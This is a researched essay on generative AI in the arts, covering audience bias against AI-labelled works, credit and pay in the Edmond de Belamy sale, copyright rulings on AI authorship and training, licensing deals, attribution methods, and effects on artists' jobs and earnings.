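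All these tests used tools that were more than a year old by late 2026. People would probably do worse with the current ones, unless they have since learned to listen and look more carefully.

### The same work under two labels

To find out whether people mind the use of AI, researchers show them the same work under different descriptions. They often express the difference in ratings as *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

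The best summary for visual art is *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025), a meta-analysis of many such experiments. An AI label had a moderate negative effect on judgments of a work's meaning, such as how profound or creative it seemed. It had small negative effects on emotional responses, including liking, and on the perception of simple features such as colour, though only six studies covered perception.

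Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, reports that the effects were weaker among younger people, and in laboratories and galleries than online. De Rooij thinks the resistance may pass, as the resistance to photography did. But the young people in these studies may also become more critical as they get older. Many of the experiments presented AI as an artist working alone, which probably provoked a stronger reaction than a work by someone who used a model for part of it would have. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (2023) found that people valued work described as a collaboration less than human work but more than AI work.

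Newer experiments show an effect in the same direction, but its size varies. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Will people embrace AI art?*, asked 60 Chinese students to rate 80 generated paintings, half labelled as human work. The human label raised ratings for creativity (*d* = 0.63), liking (*d* = 0.73) and aesthetic value (*d* = 0.92). These are large effects, but a common formula for comparing ratings from the same people gives only 0.44 to 0.65 from the same test results. Each human label also included an invented name, such as "Painted by Sabrika", so the students may have responded partly to the name and not just to the idea that a human made the painting.

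The effect in music seems to be smaller. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, played generated tracks to 178 people. Those who thought the tracks were film soundtracks gave them an average of 3.18 out of 5, compared with 2.88 from those who knew AI had made them. When the researchers adjusted for listeners' attitudes to AI, personality and musical habits, the gap shrank to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that attitudes explain most of the gap, but the experiment may have been too small to settle the matter, because its results are compatible with a gap anywhere from zero to 0.43. The choice of generator made a clearer difference, since listeners rated Suno's tracks 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's.

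A label can also change how often listeners imagine a story while hearing music. In *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) played eight instrumental pieces to 300 Americans, four by composers such as Mozart and four by a program. Listeners imagined a story for 57 per cent of the pieces labelled human and 50 per cent of those labelled AI. Whether a person or the program had actually composed the piece made no significant difference.

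A study of fiction found a similar result. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) reports that 556 people favoured literary passages labelled as human-written by 13.7 percentage points. Thirteen AI models that judged the same passages showed a bias of 34.3 points. Companies that use a model to grade creative work should probably withhold the author's identity from it.

### Why a label matters

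**Effort.** People may value a work more if they think it took a lot of effort. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a fictional AI system called SuperPainter, which had supposedly cost 500 million yuan and needed 30 to 40 minutes for each picture. Students rated paintings attributed to it as more creative, beautiful and refined than those attributed to an ordinary AI, but didn't like them significantly more, and they still rated human work highest. The result is consistent with the effort explanation but doesn't prove it, because students may also have expected such an expensive system to paint better.

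Listeners who imagine a story may be trying to follow what the composer meant. In Wu and Holmes's first study, people who sensed an intention behind a piece were more likely to imagine a story, whoever they thought had composed it. Once the researchers accounted for sensed intention, beliefs about the composer no longer predicted whether people imagined a story. In the second study, the AI label made listeners sense less intention. These results are good evidence for the explanation, but the researchers did not vary intention itself, for example by telling listeners what a person had wanted the program to express.

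People may also want a relationship with whoever made the work. Some of Stammer and colleagues' participants wrote that an artist's personality and the history behind a song affected their judgment. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they asked some students to concentrate on a painting's emotions and others on its technique. The instructions failed, as both groups paid about equal attention to emotion. Students paid more attention to emotion when a painting was labeled as human-made, but this finding was unplanned, and it concerns the painting's emotions more than a relationship with the painter.

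**Fairness to artists.** Some listeners in Stammer and colleagues' study objected that generated music exploits artists, whatever it sounds like. In Germany, 74 per cent of people think it unethical for AI companies to use protected material without consent, according to *Deezer-Studie* (Schwarzkopp, 2026). None of these experiments varied whether artists had agreed to the use of their work or received payment for it.

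Zhang and colleagues ran a related experiment, though they did not describe it in terms of fairness. They told 60 students that a company wanted a painting model to help its artists, and another 60 that the company wanted the model to replace them. Both groups preferred paintings labelled as the employees' work, but the preference was much stronger in the second group. The researchers attribute this to a sense of threat, and the second group did worry more about AI replacing people. But the students may also have wanted to protect the artists, whose jobs depended on the test. There was also no neutral group, so the difference may have arisen as much because the promise of lighter work reduced the bias as because the prospect of redundancies increased it.

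The bias may be specific to art. When Zhang and colleagues asked 102 students to rate possible uses for new materials, the labels had no significant effect. People judging whether a resin would make a good belt have less reason to care who thought of the idea.

### What people say and what they choose

Surveys show more resistance to generated music than these experiments might suggest. In a 2026 survey for Deezer, Ipsos asked 9,000 people in eight countries about generated music. The table gives results from Wendel and Schwarzkopp.

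| Answer | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Fully generated and AI-assisted music should both carry a clear label | 80% | Everyone |
| It is unacceptable for a favourite artist to make a full track with little human involvement | 54% | Everyone |
| It is acceptable for a favourite artist to produce, mix or master with AI | 45% | Everyone |
| I want to know when a service recommends fully generated music | 72% | Streaming users |
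| I would listen to it at least once, out of curiosity | 61% | Streaming users |
| I would skip it | 43% | Streaming users |
| I would like to filter it out | 41% | Streaming users |

Opinion varies widely between countries. In Brazil, 61 per cent think AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 37 per cent in the United States, where the share fell 17 points in a year.

Deezer has an interest in these answers. *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand* (Terroy, 2026) reports that the company announced them a month before it planned to launch its filter for generated songs. This is no reason to dismiss the survey, but respondents can say they want a label without having to do anything. The 41 per cent who want a filter are a better guide to how many people might act on their dislike, though they have not yet had to use one.

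According to the survey release, 74 per cent of streaming users think they have no fully generated music in their playlists, but Deezer, by its own count, found some in the playlists of 57 per cent of people who joined it from other services in October.

If the two groups were alike, at least 31 per cent of people would have a generated song without knowing it, since 57 per cent have one and only 26 per cent don't rule it out. But people who bring their playlists to a new service may have larger collections than most, and so more chances to have picked up a generated song. Some may have changed service because of Deezer's policy on AI. The 57 per cent figure also counts anyone with a single generated track, so it does not show how much generated music people play.

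In the picture test, where people chose without being told who had made each picture, 47 per cent of those with the lowest opinion of AI art chose a generated picture as their favourite. Random choice would have produced 52 per cent, so their dislike of AI art made little difference to what they picked. They were not being hypocritical, because many of them thought a human had made their favourite. In music, Figueiredo and colleagues mention an earlier study by Grötschla and others in which listeners generally preferred generated songs to similar ones by independent artists, who were easier competition than established stars would have been.

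Ordinary listening is harder to interpret, both on Deezer, which does not recommend generated tracks, and elsewhere. According to Wu and Holmes, the Velvet Sundown, a band whose songs and pictures came from AI, had more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025. But anyone who played a single song counts as a monthly listener, and they may have played it because it was on a playlist or the band was in the news.

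There is even less evidence about what people watch and buy. Generated art has sold at auction and a generated song has topped a small download chart, but neither shows what the wider public would pay for. Complaints led Amazon to withdraw its machine-voiced version of *Banana Fish*, which shows that viewers can act on their objections. But the case may not be typical, because viewers could hear that something was wrong and anime fans are unusually attached to particular voice actors.

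### Listeners who make their own songs

Audiences have long made cover versions, fan fiction and re-edited film trailers from the works they love. Generative tools let them do this without learning to sing or edit. In April 2023 an anonymous producer called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", with vocals that imitated Drake and The Weeknd. It attracted millions of plays before streaming services removed it following complaints from Universal Music.

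A year later, the comedian Willonius Hatcher used Udio, a music generator, to make "BBL Drizzy", a mock soul song about Drake. The producer Metro Boomin turned it into a beat and invited people to rap over it, and thousands did. They could join in because they already knew about Drake's feud with Kendrick Lamar. The song succeeded much as songs did in Music Lab, with each new version bringing the original to more people.

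The AI music generator Suno has two million paid subscribers and $300 million in annual revenue, according to a February 2026 Music Business Worldwide headline cited by Liu and colleagues. If all the revenue came from subscribers, each would pay an average of about $12.50 a month, roughly the price of a music streaming subscription in the United States. Some subscribers are songwriters making demos or people hoping to collect royalties, so the subscriber count does not show how many are simply fans.

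Most of the songs that Suno's users generate probably never reach a wider audience. Billboard reported in November 2025 that Suno had told investors its users made about seven million songs a day. Deezer was then receiving 50,000 generated tracks a day, which would be less than 1 per cent of Suno's output even if all of them had come from Suno. Users also share songs on Reddit, but Figueiredo and colleagues collected only 33,626 posts from its Suno community over 19 months, or fewer than 60 a day.

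Many of the other 99 per cent are failed attempts, not songs that people keep and listen to alone. One student team generated fifty or so in search of a melody, and most of them were failures. People share others privately, as a birthday present for a friend or in a family's group chat, where nobody counts them. Suno could measure how often people replay their own songs or send them to someone else, but it does not seem to have published such figures.

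The companies' rules also affect what people can share. When Universal Music settled its lawsuit against Udio in October 2025, the two companies planned a service on which fans could remix songs by artists who agreed to take part, but could not take the results elsewhere. This would protect the artists from unwanted copies, but it would also prevent another "BBL Drizzy", which spread because anyone could download the beat and post a new version.

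A song that only one person hears can still please that person, as playing the piano at home does. But it cannot become a hit, and other people cannot argue about it or recognise a sample of it. Shared music loses little if private songs replace silence or background music, but if they replace time people now spend on songs their friends also know, fewer listeners will influence one another in the way Music Lab measured.

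## Who is credited and who is paid

A song that one person generates and listens to alone needs no credits, but once it earns money, people have to agree who is credited and who gets a share. Film and music already have detailed conventions for this, which make the line between artists and support personnel unusually easy to see.

In Hollywood, the Writers Guild decides who receives credit for a script, and in disputed cases a panel of writers compares the drafts. A writer who revises someone else's original screenplay generally has to contribute at least half of the final version to share the screenplay credit. A writer who contributes 40 per cent earns a fee but no writing credit, and therefore no residuals. AI-generated text does not count as literary material under the guild's contract, so a chatbot's draft cannot reduce a writer's credit.

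Songwriters agree on percentage shares of a composition, called splits. The composition has a separate copyright from the recording, and musicians who don't count as writers get no share of it, however memorable their part is. Clyde Stubblefield played the drum solo on James Brown's "Funky Drummer" (1970), which hip-hop producers have sampled on hundreds of records, but he had no songwriting credit and earned very little from the samples. But in 2006 a British judge decided that Matthew Fisher's organ part on Procol Harum's "A Whiter Shade of Pale" (1967) made him a co-writer of the music. The judge gave him a 40 per cent share, which the House of Lords upheld in 2009.

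### The makers of *Edmond de Belamy*

Machine-learning art had no such conventions when Christie's sold the *Portrait of Edmond Belamy* in 2018. The table draws on accounts of how people made and sold the portrait in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) and *Machinic Surrogates* (Bidgoli, Kang and Cardoso Llach, 2019).

| Contributor | Contribution | Credit | Money from the sale |
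|---|---|---|---|
| Painters whose portraits were on WikiArt | The pictures the model learned from | Only as a group | None |
| Ian Goodfellow | Invented generative adversarial networks | A pun, since *bel ami* is French for "good friend" | None |
| Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala | Developed the version of the method that made the picture | None on the picture | None |
| Robbie Barrat | Adapted that version for art and put his code online | Obvious said his code had inspired theirs | None |
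| Obvious, a collective of three Parisians | Trained the model, chose and printed the picture, and promoted it | Named as its makers | The winning bid, less any seller's fee |
| Christie's | Publicised and auctioned the picture | Named as the auction house | A fee from the buyer |

The published price of $432,500 included Christie's fee, although Epstein and colleagues write that all of it went to Obvious. At the time, Christie's charged buyers 25 per cent of the first $250,000 of a winning bid and 20 per cent of the next part, so the price consisted of a $350,000 bid and an $82,500 fee. Christie's therefore earned far more from the sale than the programmer whose code the picture depended on.

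Barrat, who was 19, complained that Obvious had almost immediately begun producing work identical to the output of the trained networks he had shared. Obvious could reply that Barrat had published the code for others to use, and that nobody else had thought to frame a result and take it to Christie's. But permission to use someone's work does not settle who deserves credit for it. According to Bidgoli and colleagues, experts at Christie's evaluated a group of portraits and picked one to auction, so the collective did not choose the picture entirely on its own.

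Obvious printed part of the formula for training such networks in the corner of the canvas, where a painter would usually sign. Its press release announced that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art". The software thus got some of the credit that might have gone to Barrat or Goodfellow, while the money went to people and a company.

### What people think each contributor deserves

Epstein and colleagues tested whether this kind of language changes how people divide credit. Participants read a story based on the Belamy case, with an AI and four human roles: an artist who trained the model, a curator who chose the picture and took it to auction, a technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and a crowd who had produced the works the model learned from. In some versions, a prestigious auction house sold the picture, while in others the picture broke copyright law and led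 to a fine.

In the first study, participants who were above the median in seeing the AI as humanlike gave it more responsibility, with an average rating of 4.75 against 3.03. They also gave more to the technologist and the crowd but not to the artist, whose share of the total was therefore smaller.

That study could not show whether seeing the AI as humanlike caused these differences, so a second study, with about 320 people, varied the description of the AI. Some participants read about a tool that an artist used, and others about an AI artist that acted for itself. Those who read about the AI artist assigned less responsibility to the human artist and more to the technologist and the AI. All participants also divided $400,000 in prize money or fines among the four people, and this group again gave the human artist less and the technologist more. The crowd's share did not change significantly.

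If these results apply to the Belamy sale, Obvious's story made its own contribution seem smaller. The story may have raised the price by making the picture seem unprecedented, but it also gave people a reason to ask who had written the algorithm. Under every description, participants ranked the artist first, then the curator, the technologist and finally the crowd. Most people seem to share the convention that those who supply materials are support personnel, even when the materials are paintings.

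The AI in the story of an AI artist both acted more independently and had more human traits than the AI in the other story, so Epstein and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered. They also recruited participants from an online marketplace for small tasks, years before most people had used an image generator.

A later experiment, *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, asked 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore about text from language models. Participants generally gave users more credit for a good result if the model had been fine-tuned on the user's own writing. By analogy, an illustrator who trains a model on their own drawings might get more credit than someone who only types a prompt. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* compares writing a prompt with commissioning a painting. Patrons dictated much of what appears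 on the Sistine Chapel ceiling, but few people consider the pope Michelangelo's collaborator.

### Can software be an artist?

The computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann argued in *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018) that computers cannot create art, at least as people understand software today. He starts from the view that art is a social activity, then looks at earlier technologies that automated part of an artist's work. A camera records a scene without anyone drawing it, and animation software fills in much of a character's movement, but audiences came to credit photographers and animators, not their equipment. Hertzmann concludes that generative models are another such tool, because only a social agent can be an artist and a program is not a social agent.

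The conclusion depends on how people relate to software, which may change. Youngblood and colleagues note that people treat the same tool as a friend, a student or a manager. But they also describe musicians who believed they were improvising with an AI when a hidden person was responding. They felt free from social judgment and took more risks. This supports Hertzmann, because musicians who saw the AI as a full social partner would presumably have cared what it thought of them.

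Other scholars describe human and machine as co-creators of work that neither could claim alone. Bidgoli and colleagues think this leaves out the people who built the machine. They call the machine a "machinic surrogate", meaning that it stands in for its makers, so an artist who uses it collaborates with them indirectly. In *My Artificial Muse*, for example, Mario Klingemann and others built a system that turns a pose into a picture. Audiences voted for a pose, and Albert Barqué-Duran spent three days painting the result on a canvas four metres wide. Klingemann took no part in the performance, but his choices of models and training pictures affected every picture the audience could get.

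On this view, authorship could extend to everyone involved, which is generous but hard to apply. So many players of the online game *Quick, Draw!* supplied sketches for a drawing model that each made only a slight difference. Film-makers deal with a similar problem by listing hundreds of people under their jobs and calling very few of them authors. If credits work like this, Hertzmann's argument is compatible with that of Bidgoli and colleagues, because credits can name the toolmakers without calling them artists.

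Youngblood and colleagues treat algorithms as members of a creative collective. That may be a good way to study where new ideas come from, but it is less useful for deciding how to divide credit and money. A program can't benefit from credit or spend money, so any assigned to it goes to someone else, most likely the company that owns it.

### Who can own a generated work

Copyright lets owners stop others from copying a work, so they can sell licences to use it. American law protects only what a human created. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this rule by naming his AI system as the sole author of a picture. Courts rejected the claim in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Because Thaler credited only the machine, the case did not establish how much a person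 has to contribute for a work to be protected.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) gives the fullest official account of what people can own in work made with AI. They can hold copyright in their own words or images that remain recognisable in the result, in creative changes they make to generated material, and in their creative arrangement of it. The Office concluded that prompts alone are not enough with the tools then available, because a prompt conveys what the user wants but the model determines how the picture expresses it. The Office had already applied this distinction to the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, where, as Mills recounts, it protected the text and arrangement, which a person had made, but not the generated images.

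*Allen v. Perlmutter* is the hardest test so far. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts in Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He applied to register it with the Copyright Office without mentioning AI, but the Office already knew about the picture from the news. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* reports that the Office asked him to leave the AI-generated parts out of his claim and that he refused.

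Allen compares Midjourney to a camera, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. He relies on an 1884 Supreme Court decision that protected a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting. A photographer doesn't draw every leaf on a tree, so copyright cannot depend on making every detail by hand. But a photographer who moves a lamp can usually predict how the shadows will change, whereas the same prompt can produce quite different pictures. Writing many prompts isn't enough by itself to earn copyright, because American copyright depends on originality rather than effort.

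Allen's better argument is that he kept revising until the picture matched what he had in mind. This argument would be even stronger for someone using newer tools that can edit one part of a picture. In January 2026 the Copyright Office asked the court to uphold its refusal, and the court seems not to have ruled as of late 2026.

A lot of money can depend on who owns an AI-generated work. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* on a legal fight over Tung Tung Sahur, an internet character who looks like a cartoon stick. Its creator made it with seven prompts. If nobody owns the character, anyone can sell toys of it. Many other works will be partly protected. For example, Telisha Jones writes the lyrics that Xania Monet sings, so she can own the words even if the generated melody and voice are free to copy.

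Britain has had a different rule since 1988, under which the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the necessary arrangements for it. Courts have hardly tested this rule, and it is unclear whether the author would be the user or the company behind the model.

### Whether developers may train on other people's work

Whether a user owns a generated picture is a separate question from whether the developer had the right to train on other people's pictures. In the main rulings on training and on what models retain from it, courts have reached different conclusions.

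| Case | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Federal court in California, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Federal court in California, June 2025 | Meta won because the authors had too little evidence of harm |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | High Court in London, November 2025 | Stable Diffusion is not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs |
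| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Regional court in Munich, November 2025 | OpenAI infringed copyright in nine songs whose lyrics its models had memorised |
| *Kneschke v. LAION* | Appeal court in Hamburg, December 2025 | LAION was allowed to copy a photograph while building its dataset |
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* | US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, September 2026 | Training a legal search tool on a rival's summaries was not fair use |

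American developers rely on fair use, an exception to copyright that lets people copy without permission in some circumstances. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. A use with a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, is more likely to qualify.

The two Californian judges disagreed about how training AI models affects the market for copyrighted works. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. In *Kadrey*, as the lawyer Jenifer Wallis recounts, Judge Vince Chhabria called the comparison "inapt" because it played down the harm to the market. He thought a model might flood the market with competing works, which a schoolchild could not do. He also rejected the argument that requiring payment would stop progress, and wrote that if companies need the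 works, "they will figure out a way to compensate copyright holders". He ruled for Meta only because of the evidence in front of him.

The Third Circuit's decision was the first by an American appeals court on AI training and fair use. Editors at Westlaw, a legal database, had written summaries to help lawyers find passages in court opinions, and ROSS had used them. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the judges found the use "minimally transformative at best", because ROSS was building a product for the same customers. ROSS's users never saw the summaries, but this did not help its case.

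It is uncertain how far this ruling affects art. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that ROSS competed unusually directly with the owner of the training data, and that legal summaries are less creative than most works in these disputes. Artists' work is more creative, which should help them because copyright protects a song more strongly than a summary. But the less direct competition may not help them, since a generated song rarely replaces one particular song the way ROSS could have replaced Westlaw.

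Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision on other grounds. When an idea can be stated in only a few ways, protecting the wording can amount to protecting the idea, and the group thinks the judges misapplied this principle to Westlaw's summaries. The criticism matters less for art, since a painter can paint a street in Paris in many ways.

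Another dispute is whether a lost licence fee counts as harm. In a brief supporting authors and publishers suing OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that it does, because a market in training licences already exists. Each new licence adds to the evidence for such a market. Developers answer that the argument is circular, since owners are entitled to a fee only if the use is not fair. Both Californian judges agreed with the developers. But *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) explains that the trial judge in *ROSS* had counted harm to a potential market for legal training data.

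American courts had not settled the question as of November 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). Cases closer to visual art are still under way. In April a California judge let most of Getty's American suit against Stability AI proceed (AI Law Wiki, *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026*, 2026).

In the London case, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The court therefore ruled mainly on whether the finished model was an illegal copy, and decided that it was not because it does not store the photographs. The Munich court, by contrast, found that a language model did contain copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts could make it reproduce them almost word for word. The decisions are easier to reconcile given that the language model had memorised the lyrics, which were short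 and popular, whereas an image model memorises very few of its training pictures.

German courts have been more lenient about data collection. European law allows people to copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved the rights in a machine-readable form. The photographer Robert Kneschke lost his case against LAION partly because the Hamburg court did not think a notice on a picture agency's website met this condition. Artists who want to opt out therefore have to know the rule and use the right format, usually before anyone copies their work.

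### Who negotiates the licences

Some developers have begun to pay while these cases continue. The three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio first, and Warner settled with both Suno and Udio in November 2025. The settlements came with licences for new services, and Suno said it would replace its existing models with licensed ones.

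Labels negotiate over recordings, which they usually own. Music publishers and collecting societies, which gather royalties for songwriters, negotiate over compositions. Musicians who are neither stars nor songwriters have little say in either negotiation. Under Warner's agreement with Suno, artists and songwriters can decide whether new songs may use their names, images, voices and compositions. Recordings aren't on that list, so singers may be able to stop Suno's users from imitating their voices but not stop Suno from training on their old records.

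The record companies have not published how much Suno and Udio paid or how they will calculate each artist's share. Irving Azoff, a veteran manager who founded the Music Artists Coalition, responded to Universal's agreement with Udio by warning that artists could end up with scraps. Outsiders cannot judge whether he was right while the terms are secret.

Collecting societies have been more open. GEMA, the German society that sued OpenAI, proposed a licence in 2024 that would give songwriters and publishers 30 per cent of a generator's net income, plus a share of what the generated music earns later. In September 2025 the Swedish society Stim introduced a licence that also combines payment for training with a share of revenue. Its first customer was Songfox, a small start-up, which shows that such an arrangement is possible but not that the largest companies will accept it.

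The clearest figures come from books. After Judge Alsup's ruling on pirated copies, Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which received final approval in July 2026. It pays roughly $3,100 for each of about 480,000 books, before lawyers' fees. For most general books, the author and publisher split the money equally unless they agree otherwise. Only books with a timely copyright registration qualified. A similar settlement over pictures could exclude many illustrators, because they seldom register each drawing.

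In visual art, stock agencies have set their own terms. Shutterstock licenses its pictures as training data, shares the income with the people who made them, and lets contributors opt out of future datasets. Adobe has paid bonuses to contributors whose pictures it used to train its image generator, based on how many pictures they had supplied and how often customers had licensed them. Adobe Stock contributors had no separate right to refuse training, because Adobe relied on the agreement they had already accepted.

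### Why it is hard to trace an output to its sources

An obvious way to divide the money would be to pay each artist according to how much their work affected each output. In principle, one can define the effect of a training work *i* on a generated picture as:

Effect of *i* = score(model trained on everything) − score(model trained on everything except *i*)

The score measures how readily a model would produce that picture. Calculating each work's effect on the score exactly would mean retraining the model without that work, which is infeasible with a billion images. Training also involves chance, so two models trained on the same data differ slightly, and this difference can easily be larger than the effect of removing one work.

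The definition can also be unfair. Suppose two nearly identical recordings could each teach a model a certain drum sound. If developers remove either one, the model still learns the sound from the other, so both recordings get a score of zero. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging a work's contribution over every order in which the works could have been added. In each order, the recording added first gets all the credit for the sound, so each receives half on average. But twenty works have more than two quintillion possible orders, so researchers can only approximate the result for real datasets.

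| Method | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | Finds the training works that most resemble the output | A work can resemble the output without having influenced it |
| Influence estimates | Use the model's internal calculations to estimate what would change without a work | The estimates are rough for large models |
| Unlearning | Makes the model forget an output, then checks which training works it now handles worse | It requires access to the model and its training data |
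| Separate models | Fine-tune a model on one artist's work and record each use | They miss the works behind the original model |

Researchers can check these methods only when they already know which pictures influenced an output. In 2023 Sheng-Yu Wang, Alexei Efros and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on a few chosen pictures, generated new ones, and tested whether various methods could pick out the chosen pictures from a large collection. Success on such a test shows that a method can find a strong, recent influence. It is weaker evidence that the method works on an ordinary output, which millions of pictures may each have influenced slightly.

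Attribution is more useful for finding near copies, or for estimating the influence of a whole catalogue, than for assigning a fraction of a cent to each work. Stim's licence requires technology that traces outputs to the songs that influenced them. Songwriters will have to trust the results unless independent researchers can examine the model and its data.

Simpler rules don't require tracing, but each favours different people. Suppose two songwriters share €1,000. One has written 90 songs with a million streams in total, and the other has written 10 with nine million. The first gets €900 if payment is by number of songs, but €100 if it is by streams. Neither rule measures what the model learned from each songwriter's work. Payment by song also rewards anyone who uploads a large number of generated tracks, unless the licence excludes them.

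## Jobs, incomes and the amount of work produced

Royalties and licence fees only help people whose work still sells. The broadest evidence on artists' earnings is American. In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (2025), Christos Makridis of Arizona State University looked at how pay and employment changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Artists' pay in the official statistics

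Makridis used an existing index to identify which artists a language model could affect most. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues built the index for *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) from a database that splits 1,016 American occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time each task takes. An occupation's score is roughly the share of its tasks that qualify. Music directors and composers score about 0.70, special-effects artists and animators 0.54, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04. A high score does not predict job losses, because the index does not distinguish tools that help workers from tools that replace them.

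Makridis then used difference-in-differences, which compares the changes in two groups. For example, if pay rose after 2022 by 6 per cent in the more exposed occupations and by 8 per cent in the less exposed ones, the estimated effect would be a loss of 2 percentage points. This assumes that pay would otherwise have risen equally in both groups. The results in the table are from his summary for Gallup, *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*.

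| Data | Whom they cover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, 2017–2024 | Artists on a payroll | No clear difference in pay; somewhat weaker job growth in some exposed occupations in 2023 |
| American Community Survey, 2017–2024 | Employed and self-employed artists | Slightly higher earnings in exposed occupations in 2023, fading in 2024; more hours worked from 2022 to 2024 |
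| Gallup's workforce panel, from 2023 | Artists and other workers | About one artist in four uses AI frequently, compared with one worker in five overall |

So artists' earnings did not collapse in the first two years. The longer hours are harder to interpret. If hours rose by more than earnings, artists earned less per hour, but the rise in hours began in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), Makridis cautions that the standard errors were high and that the effects may change as more people adopt the technology.

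A more serious limitation for the arts is that the index measures exposure to models that write text and code. An actor's score of 0.18 is therefore a poor measure of exposure to digital replicas or synthetic performers. This limitation could also bias the comparison. If image generators took work from artists with low exposure scores, pay in the comparison group would fall too, and the gap between the groups would understate the damage. The data also end in 2024, before song and video generators came close to their present quality.

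### Commissions on freelance websites

Freelance websites should show the effects of AI sooner than employment statistics do, because someone who needs a logo can stop hiring designers, while an employer can't quickly rewrite a permanent job that includes meetings, emails and dealing with clients. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes Hui, Reshef and Zhou's study of one such site, Upwork. They compared freelancers in services exposed to AI with those in services they expected it to affect little, such as data entry. After ChatGPT's release, copyeditors, proofreaders and similar workers won about 2 per cent fewer contracts a month and earned about 5 per cent less on the site. The losses were about as large for designers and others exposed to DALL-E 2 and Midjourney.

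The data cover only the first six to eight months after each release, and the losses were still growing at the end of that period. Freelancers with the best records lost more than others in the same occupation. The researchers suggest that the tools let weaker freelancers produce similar work, so clients had less reason to pay extra for a good reputation. Repeating the study would require a different comparison group, because the original group included video editors.

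Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, report a larger effect on another measure, the number of job posts. Image generators reduced posts for related work by 17 per cent. Posts for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent compared with those for jobs that need manual skills. Posts can fall by more than each freelancer's earnings if some freelancers leave the site and the rest share the remaining work. The remaining writing and coding jobs were also more complex and better paid.

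*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) notes that Jing Liu and colleagues found no loss in image work in 2023, perhaps because the image tools of the time could do little. That explanation would not apply to today's tools, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on any one percentage.

Small jobs may be the most vulnerable. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for work such as writing and translation fell most for short-term jobs. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports that AI-related projects on Upwork have fixed budgets about 52 per cent higher than other projects of the same kind posted in the same month. These projects also combine more tasks, so the bigger budgets may not mean higher hourly pay. A client who used to buy a logo might now generate one and hire somebody only for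 a whole campaign, which would favour experienced designers over those who can so far only do logos.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 11 of whom worked in design and media. Ten of those 11 used generative AI. Seven said it was replacing work, and six of those seven used it themselves. One graphic designer said AI takes at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days.

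### An image marketplace lets generated pictures in

Freelance websites show what clients ask for but not what they use instead. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, could see both in the records of a large stock-image marketplace. Its customers, such as businesses and journalists, pay a subscription. Every image costs the same, and the artist gets 33 per cent of the net price. In December 2022 the marketplace began to accept generated images if artists labelled them. It excluded them from some subjects for legal reasons, mainly to do with brand names, and Goldberg and Lam used these subjects as the comparison group.

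The table gives newer estimates from *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026). The researchers infer a picture's quality from how well that kind of picture could be expected to sell.

| Measure | All images | Images made without generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Images produced | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Estimated quality | +10% | +2% |

Customers bought 182 pictures for every 100 they would otherwise have bought. Of these, 72 were conventional and 110 were generated. This was a large gain for customers and the marketplace, but a large loss for conventional artists as a group. The number of conventional artists fell by about the same proportion as their sales, so those who stayed each sold roughly as many pictures as before. A survey of only the remaining artists might therefore not show the loss.

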